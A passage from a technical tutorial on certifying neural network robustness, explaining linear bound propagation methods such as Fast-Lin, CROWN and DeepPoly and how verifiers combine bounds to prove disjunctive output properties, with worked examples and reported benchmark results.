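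In the running example, the first margin is g1 = 3 − 4·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2 + 2). The input of the first neuron is x1, which lies between −ε and ε, so its chord is (x1 + ε)/2. Its coefficient is −4, which calls for the upper line. The neuron with input x2 + 2 is always active for ε up to 2. Substituting gives

g1 ≥ 3 − 2(x1 + ε) − (x2 + 2) = 1 − 2ε − 2·x1 − x2

For g2, the unstable neuron has the input −x1, so the sign of x1 changes:

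g2 ≥ 1 − 2ε + 2·x1 − x2

The slope α does not appear in either bound, since no unstable neuron has a positive coefficient.

The method needs the limits l and u of every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. In the first hidden layer, they follow directly from the ball. For later layers, the method treats each neuron's input as the output of a shorter network and substitutes backwards one layer at a time. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), contains an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), and a neuron in the next layer receives p + q. Interval arithmetic bounds p and q by 2 each, which gives an upper limit of 4 for their sum. The chords give p ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and q ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding them cancels x2 and gives p + q ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which is closer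 to the true maximum of 2.

### The minimum over the ball

To minimise L·x + b, write x as x0 + d, where every coordinate of d lies between −ε and ε. The expression becomes L·x0 + b plus a sum of terms Li·di. The coordinates of d vary independently, so each term can take its smallest value regardless of the others. If Li is positive, the best choice is di = −ε, and if it is negative, di = ε. Either way the term equals −ε|Li|, and the minimum is

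L·x0 + b − ε·‖L‖₁,   where ‖L‖₁ = |L1| + … + |Ln|.

The formula contains the 1-norm of L, the sum of its absolute values, because the infinity-norm ball lets every coordinate move by the full ε at once. If the ball instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to ε, the coordinates could not all move that far together, and the formula would contain the Euclidean norm of L. In general, a p-norm ball leads to the dual norm, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a box with unequal sides, such as the input regions of ACAS Xu, x0 is the centre and each |Li| is multiplied by half the width of its side.

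In the running example, x0 is (0, 0) and b is 1 − 2ε. The vector L is (−2, −1) for g1 and (2, −1) for g2, so its 1-norm is 3 in both cases. The minimum of each bound is therefore 1 − 2ε − 3ε = 1 − 5ε.

| Radius ε | Linear lower bound on g1 | Linear lower bound on g2 | Minimum of each | True min-max value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 − 2·x1 − x2 | 0.8 + 2·x1 − x2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 − 2·x1 − x2 | 0.4 + 2·x1 − x2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

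At a radius of 0.1, the bound on either margin is enough to prove the property. At 0.3, neither is enough, although the property is true. Tighter bounds on the separate margins would not help, because 1 − 5ε is the exact minimum of each margin. Interval arithmetic also gives 1 − 5ε here, but the linear bounds are more useful because their x1 coefficients have opposite signs, so x1 at least partly cancels if a verifier averages the bounds before minimising.

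### Bounding the margin instead of the outputs

Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting can give a looser bound than bounding the margin directly. Suppose the outputs are 3·x1 + 1 and 2·x1, with x1 between −ε and ε. The first is at least 1 − 3ε and the second is at most 2ε, so separate bounds give a margin of at least 1 − 5ε. The margin itself is x1 + 1, which is at least 1 − ε. The separate bound is looser because it uses x1 = −ε for the first output and x1 = ε for the second, although x1 has the same value in both.

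Bounding the margin directly takes no extra work. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that subtracting one row of the last layer's weights from the other produces a network whose only output is the margin.

Bounding the margin directly can prove a property that separate output bounds cannot. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the outputs are p + q + r + 1 and r, where r = ReLU(p − q). The first output is at least 1 and the second can reach 2, so separate bounds give a lower bound of −1 on the margin, which does not prove that the first output is larger. When the margin is computed directly, r cancels, leaving p + q + 1, which is at least 1. In the running example, separate bounds are just as tight, because y0 depends only on x2 and the other two outputs only on x1.

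### Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

The early methods differ mainly in how they choose the lower line. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, makes it parallel to the chord, so α = u/(u − l). The upper and lower bounds on a neuron then differ only in their constants, which saves computation. On small networks, Fast-Lin ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver Reluplex, but it certified radii two to three times smaller than the true ones. On larger networks, it was 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve linear programs, and its radii were usually within about 10% of theirs.

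CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) chooses the lower line's slope α separately for each neuron, setting it to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The area is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2, which is linear in α and therefore smallest at 0 or 1. On large MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, CROWN certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's in about twice the time. It also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the two bounding lines.

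DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, also picks whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 gives the smaller area. It supports convolutional networks and accounts for rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Keeping both lower lines for each neuron would describe the ReLU more accurately, but according to the paper, the number of constraints could then explode as the analysis moves through the layers.

### Optimising the slopes

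The smallest area does not always give the best bound. Consider the margin y2 − y1 in the running example, which equals 4·ReLU(x1) − 4·ReLU(−x1). Here ReLU(x1) has a positive coefficient, so its lower line matters. Substituting gives the linear lower bound (2 + 4α)·x1 − 2ε, whose minimum is −4ε(1 + α). Both neurons have l = −ε and u = ε, so the slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas, and the methods resolve the tie differently:

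| Method | Slope α | Lower bound on y2 − y1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 0 | −4ε |
| Fast-Lin | 1/2 | −6ε |
| CROWN | 1 | −8ε |

The true minimum is −4ε, so DeepPoly's choice is exact here and CROWN's is off by a factor of two. Other margins need other slopes. For example, ReLU(x1) − 0.5·x1 equals 0.5·|x1|, so its minimum is 0. A slope of 1/2 gives this exact bound, but a slope of 0 or 1 gives only −0.5ε.

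Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a verifier can treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and search for the values that give the highest bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this with the gradient methods and graphics processors that people use to train networks. The usual name for this technique is α-CROWN. In the example above, the derivative of the bound with respect to α is −4ε, so each gradient step lowers α until it reaches 0. Like the search for good weights λ, this search can stop at any time. (The paper's formula for the lower bound prints a minimum over the slopes where it needs a maximum.)

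If the neuron limits l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the chord and both lower lines. Xu and colleagues can sometimes get a tighter bound than that program because they also optimize the slopes to tighten the hidden neurons' limits, which brings the chords closer to the ReLUs. Their complete verifier, which combines these bounds with branch and bound, was about 30 times faster than a basic version built on linear programs.

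### Looseness grows with depth and radius

Each chord adds error, and the errors accumulate across layers. If the limits in one layer are too wide, the chords there lie further above the ReLUs, which widens the limits in the next layer and makes more of its neurons unstable. Weng and colleagues' results on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer show the effect of depth. They report the certified radius and the radius at which an attack succeeds, each averaged over 100 images. The true robust radius lies between the two.

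| Layers | Radius certified by Fast-Lin | Radius at which an attack succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 15.8 |

The attack radius hardly changes while the certified radius falls by almost three quarters, so most of the decline probably comes from looseness in the bound. On the same images, CROWN raises the certified radius of the four-layer network to 0.0100, but the attack radius is still 13 times larger.

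A larger radius has a similar effect. In a very small ball, most neurons are stable and the bounds are nearly exact. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable and the gaps under their chords widen. In the running example, the widest gap is ε/2. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the verified error of MNIST networks, which is the share of test images for which a method cannot prove the right answer. With CROWN, the error was 7% at a radius of 0.1, 24% at 0.2, 65% at 0.3 and 99.6% at 0.4.

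These networks had been trained to do well under interval bounds, and plain intervals gave an error of only 17% at a radius of 0.4. Because both methods are sound, at least 83% of the images were safe, and almost all of CROWN's failures there were due to looseness. Linear bounds can be looser than intervals partly because a lower line with a positive slope falls below zero when the neuron's input is negative, whereas an interval's lower end is never below 0. The same happens with y2 − y1 in the running example, where intervals give a lower bound of −4ε and CROWN's slope gives −8ε.

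### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

The chord and the two lines 0 and z form a triangle around the graph of an unstable ReLU. This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no convex description of the ReLU alone can be tighter. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the linear programs that apply this triangle to every neuron. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a much faster approximation, and the smallest radii at which attacks succeeded were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. The paper also proves that the same limit applies to several dual formulations that look quite different.

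The small network of Singh and colleagues shows why the bound is loose. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, p and q both equal 1, but each triangle allows 1.5, so the linear program also gives 3 as the upper limit on p + q. Each triangle constrains only one neuron, so together they don't capture that p and q cannot both be large. Adding the joint constraint p + q ≤ 2 gives the true maximum.

Methods that treat neurons individually can also get past the limit. The triangle describes a neuron as a function of one number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes it as a function of all its inputs, which gives a tighter relaxation. A fast propagation method based on this idea proved more than any method restricted to triangles could.

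### Several neurons at once

Constraints that link neurons take a lot of computation because there are so many possible groups of neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore generate them for only two or three neurons at a time. Their method starts from DeepPoly's bounds and scores each unstable neuron by its estimated influence on the output. It then picks the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

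The new constraints bound sums and differences of the chosen neurons, with each neuron measured relative to a line from its single-neuron relaxation. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so larger groups quickly require too much computation. The method tightens the constant in a constraint by computing a separate bound for each combination of active and inactive neurons and keeping the weakest, which is valid in every case. A linear program solver then uses the constraints to tighten the bounds throughout the network. In the paper's worked example, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on an output that should not be negative, and the extra constraints raise it to 0.1.

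Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours per query. They compared it with DeepPoly alone and with a version that links nearly all unstable neurons in small groups.

| Network | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly alone | Solved with a few neurons linked | Solved with nearly all neurons linked |
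|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 100 leaky ReLUs | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax layers | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Linking nearly all neurons gave the best result on one network but usually took too long. On many easy queries, DeepPoly alone was faster than either alternative because the extra constraints were unnecessary. All three versions ran inside Marabou, so the results do not show how the method compares with verifiers that optimise their slopes on graphics processors.

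### Cutting planes

Another way to link neurons is to give each unstable one a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The problem is exact but slow to solve when every z must be 0 or 1. Letting z take any value from 0 to 1 turns the problem into a linear program, whose solutions may contain impossible half-active neurons. A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that removes some of these fractional solutions without removing any whole-number solution that matters.

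An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, takes its cutting planes from a general-purpose integer programming solver and uses them in bound propagation. On large networks, the solver may run out of time before returning any. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) instead derives them from cases the verifier has already settled while splitting neurons. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that make neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. Any counterexample must then make at least one of them active, so the constraint z1 + z3 ≥ 1 is valid in every remaining case, even where the verifier has not yet split either neuron.

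The constraint is stronger if it involves fewer neurons, so the method checks whether the proof still works without some of the splits. If the split on neuron 3 alone is enough, the constraint becomes z3 ≥ 1, which fixes that neuron as active. The method produces hundreds of useful cutting planes per problem. It also works on networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (image datasets with 100 and 200 classes) that were too large for the solver-based method. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2024.

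### Beyond ReLU networks and open models

Backward substitution works for any operation that has a linear function above it and another below it. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, apply it to sine functions and to the multiplications inside transformers. Splitting a curved function's input range at 0 does not make the function linear, so they choose split points that make the linear bounds on both sides as tight as possible. On one network with sine activations, splitting raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

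The verifier normally needs access to both the weights and the input, which is a problem if a company wants to keep its model secret and a hospital wants to keep its patient data private. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) run the calculation as a cryptographic protocol between the two parties. It reveals only the final bound, and only to the data owner. The protocol uses Fast-Lin's parallel lines and takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. So far it handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Numerical precision matters especially here because backward substitution amplifies small errors, and when the bound is near zero, an error can change its sign and therefore the verdict.

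## Combining the bounds of the different disjuncts

A verifier with a linear lower bound for each margin can check the disjuncts one at a time or combine their bounds. Combining them takes little extra computation and proves some properties that separate checks cannot.

### Proving one disjunct for the whole ball

The simplest method minimises each bound over the ball and succeeds if any of the minima is non-negative. Even with exact minima, this gives only a max-min value, the largest of the separate minima, whereas the property depends on the min-max value. The two are related by the max-min inequality:

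max over i of min over x in B of gi(x)   ≤   min over x in B of max over i of gi(x).

To prove the inequality, take any disjunct i and any input x in the ball. The minimum of gi over the ball is at most gi(x), which is at most the largest margin at x. This holds for every i, so the left-hand side is at most the largest margin at x. That holds for every x, so the left-hand side is at most the minimum of the largest margin over the ball, which is the right-hand side.

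The method is therefore sound, but it fails to certify some true properties, such as the running example with a radius of 0.3, where the left-hand side is −0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.7.

Verifiers can bound all the disjuncts in one pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that appends a matrix to the network as a final layer, with the disjuncts of an "or" stacked in it. For the running example, the rows would be (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), which turn the outputs (y0, y1, y2) into the margins y1 − y0 and y2 − y0. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that α,β-CROWN also bounds the margins as a single vector. A positive lower bound on any entry proves the property for the whole region. α,β-CROWN also splits the region into smaller ones, so it can prove different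 disjuncts on different pieces.

The tutorial's example of an "or" is an implication from control engineering, which says that a safety condition must hold if the state of a system is inside a trigger region. The disjuncts are "the state is outside the trigger region" and "the safety condition holds". When the trigger region covers only part of the box, the first disjunct fails inside the region, and the second may well fail outside it, where the safety condition isn't required. Suppose that the state x lies between 0 and 2, the controller's output equals x, and the output must be at most 1.5 whenever x is at most 1. The margins are x − 1 and 1.5 − x, with separate minima of −1 and −0.5. Because both minima are negative, the simplest method cannot prove the requirement without splitting, even though the requirement is true.

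### A linear program over all the bounds

At every input, the largest margin is at least as large as the largest of the linear lower bounds. The smallest value of this largest bound over the ball is therefore a lower bound on the min-max value. The linear program with the extra variable t computes it:

minimise t over x in B and t, subject to Li·x + bi ≤ t for every disjunct i.

The property holds if the optimal value t\* ≥ 0. Banerjee and Singh use this program for disjuncts that belong to different images, and it works the same way when all the disjuncts concern a single input.

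In the running example with a radius of 0.3, the two bounds are 0.4 − 2·x1 − x2 and 0.4 + 2·x1 − x2. The larger of them is 0.4 + 2·|x1| − x2, which is smallest at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.3. This gives t\* = 0.1, which is positive, so the property is proved. Each bound has a minimum of −0.5 when minimized separately, but these minima occur at different corners, (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3). The linear program has to use the same input for both bounds, and no input makes both negative.

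For fixed linear bounds, this test is exact. If t\* is negative, all the bounds are negative at the optimal input, so no verifier can use them to rule out a counterexample there. This input need not be a real counterexample. For example, with a radius of 0.4, t\* is −0.2, attained at the input (0, 0.4), where both true margins are 0.6.

### From the linear program to weights

The bounds depend on the slopes α, so a general-purpose solver would have to start again whenever the slopes changed. Banerjee and Singh instead derive the program's dual in four steps. The dual is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value and a simple formula for its objective.

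1. Give each constraint Li·x + bi ≤ t a multiplier λi ≥ 0, and add λi·(Li·x + bi − t) to the objective t. The added terms are zero or negative wherever the constraints hold. If we now drop the constraints and minimise the new objective over all t and all x in the ball, the result is at most t\*.
2. Collect the terms that contain t, which gives (1 − Σλi)·t, where Σ stands for the sum over all disjuncts. Since t can be any real number, the minimum is minus infinity unless this coefficient is zero. The multipliers must therefore sum to 1, which makes them weights, and t disappears.
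3. What remains is to minimise Σλi·(Li·x + bi) over the ball. This is a single linear function of x, so the 1-norm formula from the previous section applies. Writing ai = Li·x0 + bi for the value of bound i at the centre of the ball, the minimum is

   G(λ) = Σλi·ai − ε·‖Σλi·Li‖₁.

4. Choose the weights that make G(λ) as large as possible.

G(λ) is a function of the weights λ and differs from G(x), the largest margin at an input x. Using a box with unequal sides or a different norm changes the last term in the same way as it does for a single bound.

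In the running example with a radius of 0.3, a1 = a2 = 0.4, L1 = (−2, −1) and L2 = (2, −1). The choice of weights decides whether the proof succeeds:

| Weights (λ1, λ2) | Σλi·Li | 1-norm | G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 3 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 |

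Equal weights cancel the x1 terms, so changing x1 no longer lowers the average. For any radius ε up to 2, the lower bound is 1 − 3ε with equal weights, compared with 1 − 5ε for either disjunct alone. This raises the largest radius at which the method proves the property from 1/5 to 1/3.

The gain comes entirely from this kind of cancellation. If no input coordinate has a positive coefficient in one bound and a negative coefficient in another, the 1-norm of the average equals the average of the 1-norms. G(λ) is then a weighted average of the separate minima and cannot exceed the largest of them. In the controller example above, the coefficients of x have opposite signs, and with equal weights x cancels, leaving an average margin of 0.25 everywhere.

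Banerjee and Singh give a condition under which combining must help. Suppose that disjunct i has the best separate minimum. Averaging it equally with disjunct j gives a higher bound exactly when

ε·(2·‖Li‖₁ − ‖Li + Lj‖₁) > ai − aj.

The left side measures the cancellation, and the right side is the amount by which bound j is lower at the centre. In the running example at a radius of 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2 and the right side is 0. When the condition fails, a smaller weight on disjunct j may still help.

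### Why any weights are sound and the best weights lose nothing

For any valid weights and any input x in the ball,

G(λ) ≤ Σλi·(Li·x + bi) ≤ Σλi·gi(x) ≤ max over i of gi(x).

The first inequality holds because G(λ) is the minimum of the weighted bound over the ball. The second holds because each linear bound lies below its margin and the weights are non-negative. The third holds because an average cannot exceed its largest value. So G(λ) never exceeds the min-max value, and the property holds if G(λ) is non-negative. The weights need not be optimal, so the proof remains sound even if an optimiser stops early or gets stuck.

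The weights don't have to sum to exactly 1 to prove the property. They only need to be non-negative and not all zero, because if every margin were negative at some input, their weighted sum would be negative there too. Small errors in normalising the weights therefore don't invalidate the proof.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) had already used multipliers in this way, but attached them to the equations that link one layer to the next. Any multiplier values gave a valid bound, so the method could also stop at any time. It covered only "and" properties, whose conditions it could check separately, so it did not need weights for the disjuncts.

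It remains to show that the best weights give t\* itself. The linear program has an optimal solution because the ball is bounded and not empty. By the strong duality theorem, the dual of such a program also has an optimal solution, with the same value. The full dual has further multipliers for the constraints that keep x in the ball. For fixed weights, the best choice of these further multipliers gives exactly the minimum in step 3, because that minimisation is itself a linear program and the theorem applies to it too. Therefore

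max over λ of G(λ) = t\*.

The running example confirms this without the theorem. Both bounds equal 0.1 at the input (0, 0.3), so t\* is at most 0.1, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) show that it is at least 0.1.

### Tuning the weights and slopes together

Because G(λ) has an explicit formula, a verifier can improve the weights by gradient ascent. The derivative of G with respect to λi is the value of bound i at the worst input for the current weights. Each step therefore shifts weight towards the disjuncts whose bounds are highest at that input, as in the method of Baharlouei and colleagues.

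For example, with weights (0.75, 0.25) and a radius of 0.3, the worst input is (0.3, 0.3). The first bound is −0.5 there and the second is 0.7, so the second weight should grow. If it grows past 0.5, the worst input jumps to (−0.3, 0.3) and the next step reduces the second weight again. The search can therefore oscillate around the best weights, so the verifier should keep the highest value found so far. If it also starts with the separate minima, where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the result is never worse than checking the disjuncts separately.

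The same search can tune the slopes, since Li and bi are differentiable in them almost everywhere. After each step, the optimiser clips the slopes to the range from 0 to 1 and replaces the weights with the nearest valid ones. For fixed slopes, G is concave in the weights, so every local maximum is a global maximum. This does not hold in general when the slopes also vary, so the search may miss the best value.

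Tuning the slopes separately first and combining the results afterwards can fail. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the margins are

g1 = ReLU(x) − 0.1

g2 = 0.5 − x

The linear lower bound on g1 is αx − 0.1, with minimum −α − 0.1. The best slope for this disjunct alone is 0, which gives −0.1. This leaves no x term to cancel the one in g2, so the best joint bound is also −0.1. A slope of 1 is the worst for g1 alone, lowering its minimum to −1.1, but the two bounds become x − 0.1 and 0.5 − x, which average 0.2 everywhere. This proves the "or", and no slope gives a better bound, because 0.2 equals the min-max value. In all four of Banerjee and Singh's comparisons on trained networks, tuning the bounds jointly succeeded where a linear program over separately tuned bounds failed.

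### Averaging before bounding

The linear program loses no precision once the linear bounds are fixed, but bounding each margin separately can already lose too much. An alternative is to average the margins into a single linear function of the outputs, then substitute backwards through the network once.

The earlier network with one hidden neuron h and margins 1 − 2h and 2h − 0.5 shows the difference. Let h = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. Bounding the margins separately gives lower bounds of −x and 2αx − 0.5. At x = 1/6, the first is −1/6 and the second is at most −1/6 for any valid slope α, so no weights can prove the property. If the verifier instead averages the margins with equal weights first, h cancels before the verifier has to replace it with a linear bound. The average is 0.25, which proves the property.

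When the two margins are bounded separately, one bound uses the upper line of h and the other uses its lower line, so their average includes part of the gap between the lines. Averaging the margins before bounding them leaves at most one net coefficient for each neuron, which needs only one line. In a network with one hidden layer, the resulting bound is never looser than the average of separate bounds that use the same lines. It is no tighter in the running example, because no unstable neuron appears in both margins.

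The drawback is that the verifier has to repeat the backward substitution whenever the weights change. If it also tunes the slopes, it repeats the substitution at every step anyway.

### The gap left by constant weights

Even with the exact network instead of linear bounds, a single set of weights for the whole ball may not be enough. In the running example with a radius of 0.45, the margins at two of the corners are:

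| Input | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45) | −1.25 | 0.55 |
| (−0.45, 0.45) | 0.55 | −1.25 |
| Average of the two inputs | −0.35 | −0.35 |

Each margin averages −0.35 over the two corners, so any weighted average of the margins does too and must be −0.35 or lower at one corner. Equal weights reach exactly −0.35, the best value any weighting can give, although the min-max value is 0.55.

The loss comes from using the same weights for every input. Input-dependent weights of (1, 0) for x1 ≤ 0 and (0, 1) for x1 > 0 would select the larger margin at each point and give the full 0.55. With constant weights, a verifier cannot distinguish one input at which every disjunct fails from a mixture of inputs at which different disjuncts fail.

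For linear bounds, the duality proof showed that constant weights give as tight a bound as weights that vary with the input. The minimax theorem, which gives conditions for exchanging a minimum and a maximum, implies the same whenever every margin is a convex function of the input. The margins in the running example are not convex, because each contains −4 times a ReLU.

Tighter linear bounds on the same ball cannot close this gap. Each linear bound lies below its margin, so a weighted average of the bounds lies below the same weighted average of the true margins. In this example, no choice of slopes and no relaxation that links several neurons can raise the joint bound above 1 − 3ε. For radii above 1/3 and up to 1, the property is true, but proving it requires another method, such as splitting the ball so that each piece can have its own weights. Banerjee and Singh left splitting to future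 work. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), a verifier called RABBit has since applied it to perturbations shared by several inputs.

### Assuming that every disjunct fails

A verifier can also use the disjuncts to tighten the limits of the hidden neurons. At a counterexample all the margins are negative, so neuron limits that hold only where this is the case are enough to rule one out. INVPROP, a method by Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, uses this idea. To bound the input z of a neuron from below, it adds multiples of the margins and minimises

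z(x) + Σγi·gi(x)   over the ball, with every γi ≥ 0.

At a counterexample the added terms are zero or negative, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on z there. INVPROP tunes the multipliers γ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Unlike the weights λ, the multipliers need not sum to 1. INVPROP also combines the margins before bounding them.

In the running example with a radius of 0.45, the linear lower bound on g1 is 0.1 − 2·x1 − x2. Adding half of it to x1 gives 0.05 − 0.5·x2, which is at least −0.175. So x1 is at least −0.175 at any counterexample, and by symmetry it is at most 0.175. Redrawing the chords between these limits raises the two bounds to 0.65 − 2·x1 − x2 and 0.65 + 2·x1 − x2. With equal weights, their average is 0.65 − x2, which is at least 0.2, so no counterexample exists and the verifier has proved the property without splitting the ball. This doesn't contradict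 the previous limit of −0.35, because the new bounds hold only in the region where a counterexample was still possible.

Each round of tightening moves both limits on x1 inwards by (1 − ε)/2. Repeated tightening therefore proves the running example for every radius ε below 1, but it takes more rounds as ε approaches 1. A radius of 0.45 takes one round and a radius of 0.9 takes 17.

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. Each query describes a counterexample that must meet several output constraints at once, so the corresponding safe property is an "or". Of 464 queries, α,β-CROWN settled 348 without tightening the bounds of any hidden layer. Of the remaining 116, it proved 48 within five minutes each, and six more were proved with INVPROP. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, INVPROP raised the total number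 of proofs from 149 to 154.

The gains are modest, and the method requires more computation because limits in early layers now also depend on later layers. Computation grows with the square of the network's depth instead of linearly. Kotha and colleagues therefore tightened the limits in only the last two hidden layers of the object-detection network.

### Cost as the disjuncts multiply

Adding disjuncts to a single "or" takes little extra computation. According to Li and colleagues, one backward substitution takes about as long as a gradient computation. Computing the limits of the hidden neurons usually takes far more substitutions than computing the margins, and all the disjuncts can share these limits. For example, an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, whereas property φ3 adds only four margins. Once the linear bounds are known, computing G(λ) takes roughly one multiplication per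 disjunct and input coordinate. For ten disjuncts and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values, that is about 30,000 multiplications. If each disjunct has its own slopes, the number of slopes to tune grows in proportion to the number of disjuncts.

When each disjunct is itself an "and", every clause of the expanded formula needs its own weights, so three groups of ten conditions need 1,000 sets of weights. To avoid tuning all of them, Banerjee and Singh choose the condition in each group with the lowest initial bound. They tune the weights and slopes for the clause made up of these conditions, then reuse the slopes to bound all the other conditions. This is sound because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but the slopes may be poor choices for the other clauses.

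The verifier still has to check all 1,000 clauses with the resulting bounds. Banerjee and Singh check them with a single mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) instead of solving a separate problem for each clause. The program needs a number of 0-or-1 variables proportional to the number of conditions, here about 30. The solver's worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

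## Building the "or" into the network as extra layers

Some verifiers accept only the simplest output conditions, such as "this output is never negative". Such a tool can still check an "or" property if the "or" is encoded in a few layers added to the network. These layers compute the largest of the alternatives' margins from the original outputs, and the verifier bounds that number. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* assumes that every network has one output y and every query has the form y > c, since a few extra neurons can bring many other conditions into this form.

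### The maximum as a ReLU

For any two numbers a and b,

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If b is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is b. Otherwise it adds 0 and the result is a. In the running example, a is g1 = y1 − y0, b is g2 = y2 − y0, and their difference is y2 − y1. The added layers therefore compute

M = y1 − y0 + ReLU(y2 − y1),

and the safe property holds exactly when M is non-negative on the whole square. For more disjuncts, the formula can be nested, since max(a, b, c) = max(max(a, b), c). An "or" with m disjuncts needs m − 1 of these ReLUs.

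This construction goes back to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), which used it to put every verification problem into one canonical form. A linear condition becomes a final layer with one output, an "or" becomes a max-pooling unit (a standard network component that outputs its largest input), and an "and" becomes a minimum, written as −max(−a, −b). The sign of the smallest possible output then shows whether the property holds. Bunel and colleagues point out that this does not make the problem easier, but it lets one procedure prove a property with several "or"s, which earlier work had split into separate queries.

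Reluplex, one of the solvers in their comparison, had no max-pooling units, so they wrote the maximum with ReLUs. In a plain chain of layers, a must also pass through the new ReLU layer unchanged. They therefore used

max(a, b) = ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a − l) + l,

where l is a number known to lie below a everywhere in the region. The second ReLU is always active, so it passes a on exactly. The running example carries x2 through its hidden layer in the same way.

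### The slope as a weight

A bound propagator treats the added neuron like any other. To get a lower bound on M, it replaces ReLU(g2 − g1) by its lower line α·(g2 − g1), which gives

M ≥ g1 + α·(g2 − g1) = (1 − α)·g1 + α·g2.

This is a weighted average of the two margins, with weights 1 − α and α. The slope of the added neuron thus sets the weights, as λ did in the previous section, and the verifier averages the margins before bounding them.

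In the running example, the resulting lower bound on M over the square is 1 − 3ε − 2ε·|1 − 2α|. At a radius of 0.3, the outcome depends on how the verifier chooses the slope:

| Slope α | Average of the margins | Lower bound on M | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | g1 | −0.5 | DeepPoly |
| 0.5 | 0.5·g1 + 0.5·g2 | 0.1 | Fast-Lin, or an optimiser |
| 1 | g2 | −0.5 | CROWN |

Fixing the slope at 0 or 1 amounts to choosing one disjunct and trying to prove it for the whole ball. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), is 0.5 here because the bounds on g2 − g1 are symmetric about zero. A verifier that optimises its slopes can also reach 0.5 in less symmetric cases, without any code specific to "or" properties.

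With several disjuncts, the slopes multiply. For three, the weights are (1 − α1)(1 − α2), α1(1 − α2) and α2. Suitable slopes between 0 and 1 can produce any three non-negative weights that sum to 1, so nesting does not restrict the search.

A fixed slope can do worse than checking each disjunct separately. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with g1 = 0.1 and g2 = 0.5 + 1.5·x. The first disjunct is always true, so checking it separately proves the property. But g2 − g1 ranges from −1.1 to 1.9, so the usual rule of minimising the area under the relaxation sets the slope to 1. The verifier then bounds g2 alone, gets a lower bound of −1 and fails to prove the property. The rule selects the disjunct that can exceed the other by more, which may not be the one with the higher minimum.

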